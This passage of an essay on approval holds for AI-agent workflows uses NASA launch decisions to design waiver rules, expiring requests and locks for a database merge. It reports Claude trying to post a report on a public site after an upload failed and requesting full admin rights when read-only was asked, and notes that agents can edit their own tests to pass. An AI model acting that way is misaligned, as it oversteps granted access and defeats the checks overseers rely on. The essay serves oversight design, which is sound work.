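The 5% and the 43% appear to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with almost no limits. The share of users with any rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

These figures show that many users will remove a gate that interrupts them often if they are free to, even without a deadline. As with the foam, each session that ends well makes the next exception seem safer. The figures don't measure how much danger resulted. Someone who switches off prompts in a disposable test environment may be making a sensible choice, and the 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once.

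The agent can add to the pressure because it tries to get around whatever blocks its task. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another time, when someone asked for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both actions. A user in a hurry might have approved either one, since each would have let the work continue.

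### Five rules for the merge

For the customer database, the defences might become these rules.

| Defence | Case | Rule for the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Slack scheduled in advance | Artemis II | The company plans the merge for the 10th, reserves the 17th for a second attempt and promises customers their new numbers by the end of the month. |
| Criteria written early | Challenger | The criteria are final once the run starts. Anyone with a reason may tighten one during the run, but a looser one applies only from the next run. |
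| Rules that "shall not be waived" | Atlas-Centaur 67 | The live merge can't start without a backup that has passed a restore test, and nobody can delete the last such backup. The harness offers no override. |
| A waiver authority outside the schedule's chain | Columbia | The head of operations decides on waivers of the other criteria, unless the head of operations has promised someone the merge date. In that case, an executive with no stake in the date decides. |
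| "No-go" as the default | Starliner | A request that nobody answers expires as a refusal. |

Slack matters more than it seems to, because each added hold raises the chance of a delay. As an invented example, suppose the merge needs releases at hold A and hold B on the same day, the two approvers' delays are unrelated, and each approver has a 90% chance of answering within an hour. If the plan allows an hour for each, only 81% of runs stay on schedule. If it allows two hours and each approver has a 99% chance of answering by then, 98% do. An approver with an hour to spare also has less reason to skip the sampled records.

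The second date should leave enough time to fix a real problem. If the company moves a failed merge to the next morning, and then to the morning after that, everyone stays on call and nobody has time to correct the matching rule. After two failed attempts, the company should set a new date only once it understands the cause.

The argument over Challenger shows why tightening a criterion is treated differently from loosening one. Seven people died because a restriction was missing, and adding one by mistake would only have delayed the launch. Mulloy still had a point that the eve of a launch is a bad time to write a new criterion. An employee could abuse the freedom to tighten criteria by inventing objections until the merge misses its date. To discourage that, the company can require anyone who adds a criterion to say what evidence would satisfy it, as Thiokol's engineers did when they named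 a temperature.

The list of rules that nobody may waive should be short. Long rulebooks did not prevent the loss of the shuttle Columbia. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, its managers "deferred to layered and cumbersome regulations" and lost sight of the fundamentals of safety. A company that forbids waivers for fifty criteria will soon find that one is wrong and have to break its own policy to get any work done. The two rules about backups are good candidates for the list because breaking either one removes the company's means of recovery. The size of the random sample at hold A is a poor candidate because 280 clean records are nearly as reassuring as 300.

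Agent workflows also need an equivalent of NASA's ban on switching off instruments. Neither the agent nor the sales manager should be able to disable a failing test during the run or replace it with an easier one. A coding agent that can edit its own tests can meet any criterion by changing the test.

Every waiver should cover a single run, and someone above the person who signed it should receive a copy. If the same criterion needs a waiver three times in a row, the workflow should stop until the company has fixed the problem or rewritten the criterion. A limit like that would have brought the O-ring waivers to senior managers' attention by the third flight. Questions left over from one merge also need an answer before the next merge begins, whatever the due date.

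### When nobody answers

The most convenient design for a busy company lets the agent continue if nobody objects within half an hour. The agent then gets a "go" even when the approver is asleep or in a meeting. This design also puts the burden of proof on the person with doubts, who has to read the request, form an objection and send it before time runs out.

Challenger's managers relied on silence in a similar way. After Thiokol changed its recommendation, a NASA manager asked everyone on the call whether they disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was still opposed, but he had left the private discussion "feeling badly defeated" and saw no point in trying again. Asking for objections is useful in addition to a poll, but it is a poor substitute for one. At the final review before Artemis II, leaders asked for dissenting opinions only after every team had separately voted "go", and heard none.

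At hold A, an unanswered request could go through these steps:

1. The harness sends the request to the database administrator and states when it will expire.
2. Halfway to that time, it also sends the request to the administrator's deputy.
3. If neither has answered when the time runs out, the harness records a refusal and notifies the sales manager. The live records stay as they are.
4. When someone becomes available, the agent makes and tests a new backup, repeats the test merge and submits a new request. Nobody can approve the expired one.

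The last step prevents an approver who reads a midnight message at seven the next morning from releasing a merge based on records that have since changed. It takes some computing time, but no one has to argue about whether the old evidence is still good enough. The sales manager gets a notice in step 3 but can't release the hold, because the manager is the person most likely to feel pressure from the deadline.

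At hold B, the backup gets harder to restore as new orders come in. If the request expires, the emails should still not go out, but the harness should call the duty engineer at once instead of waiting for the morning. The engineer can't approve the emails but can find someone who can, or ask the database administrator whether to reverse the merge while that is still easy.

### When waiting does harm

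"No-go" is a safe default only if stopping leaves things in a safe state. When Starliner's thrusters failed near the space station, the crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA's investigation praised the decision to dock, because backing away to try again or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse and put the astronauts in greater danger.

Agents can face the same choice in more ordinary work. Suppose an agent finds at midnight that someone has published the password to the customer database. It asks for permission to change the password, but nobody will answer until eight. If the chance of a break-in is 2% an hour and a break-in would cost $100,000, waiting costs about $15,000 on average. If changing the password has a 1% chance of taking the order system offline until morning, at a cost of $20,000, acting at once costs about $200 on average.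 The figures are invented, but no plausible change to them would make waiting the better choice.

The company should settle such cases beforehand. It can approve a few protective actions that the agent may take without asking, such as replacing an exposed password or pausing a mail queue, and have the agent notify the duty engineer afterwards. The approval should name the exact actions rather than let the agent act whenever something seems urgent. Otherwise, an agent stuck on a task could treat any delay as an emergency, and an attacker could invent one in a message.

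### Workarounds

A hold may not last long if people find it unreasonable. Some engineers at the payroll company Gusto were so tired of approval prompts that they bypassed permission checks, which was one reason the company adopted auto mode. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included an action that auto mode's classifier refused. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but that also depends on how many of the refusals were correct.

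When users work around holds, it makes sense for a company to lock the few that guard irreversible actions. The lock should be on the credential, so that a user who turns off every prompt still can't delete the last backup. Locking routine prompts too may push people towards tools that the company doesn't control.

Counting workarounds can help a company find their cause. If half the staff have written a rule that skips the same prompt, the prompt is probably stopping harmless work, and the company should remove it or give the decision to an automated check. If one team keeps asking for waivers in the last week of each quarter, its deadlines are more likely the problem. Users who need an exception for an afternoon should be able to get one that expires that evening, because choosing "don't ask again" would turn the prompt off long after the rush is over.
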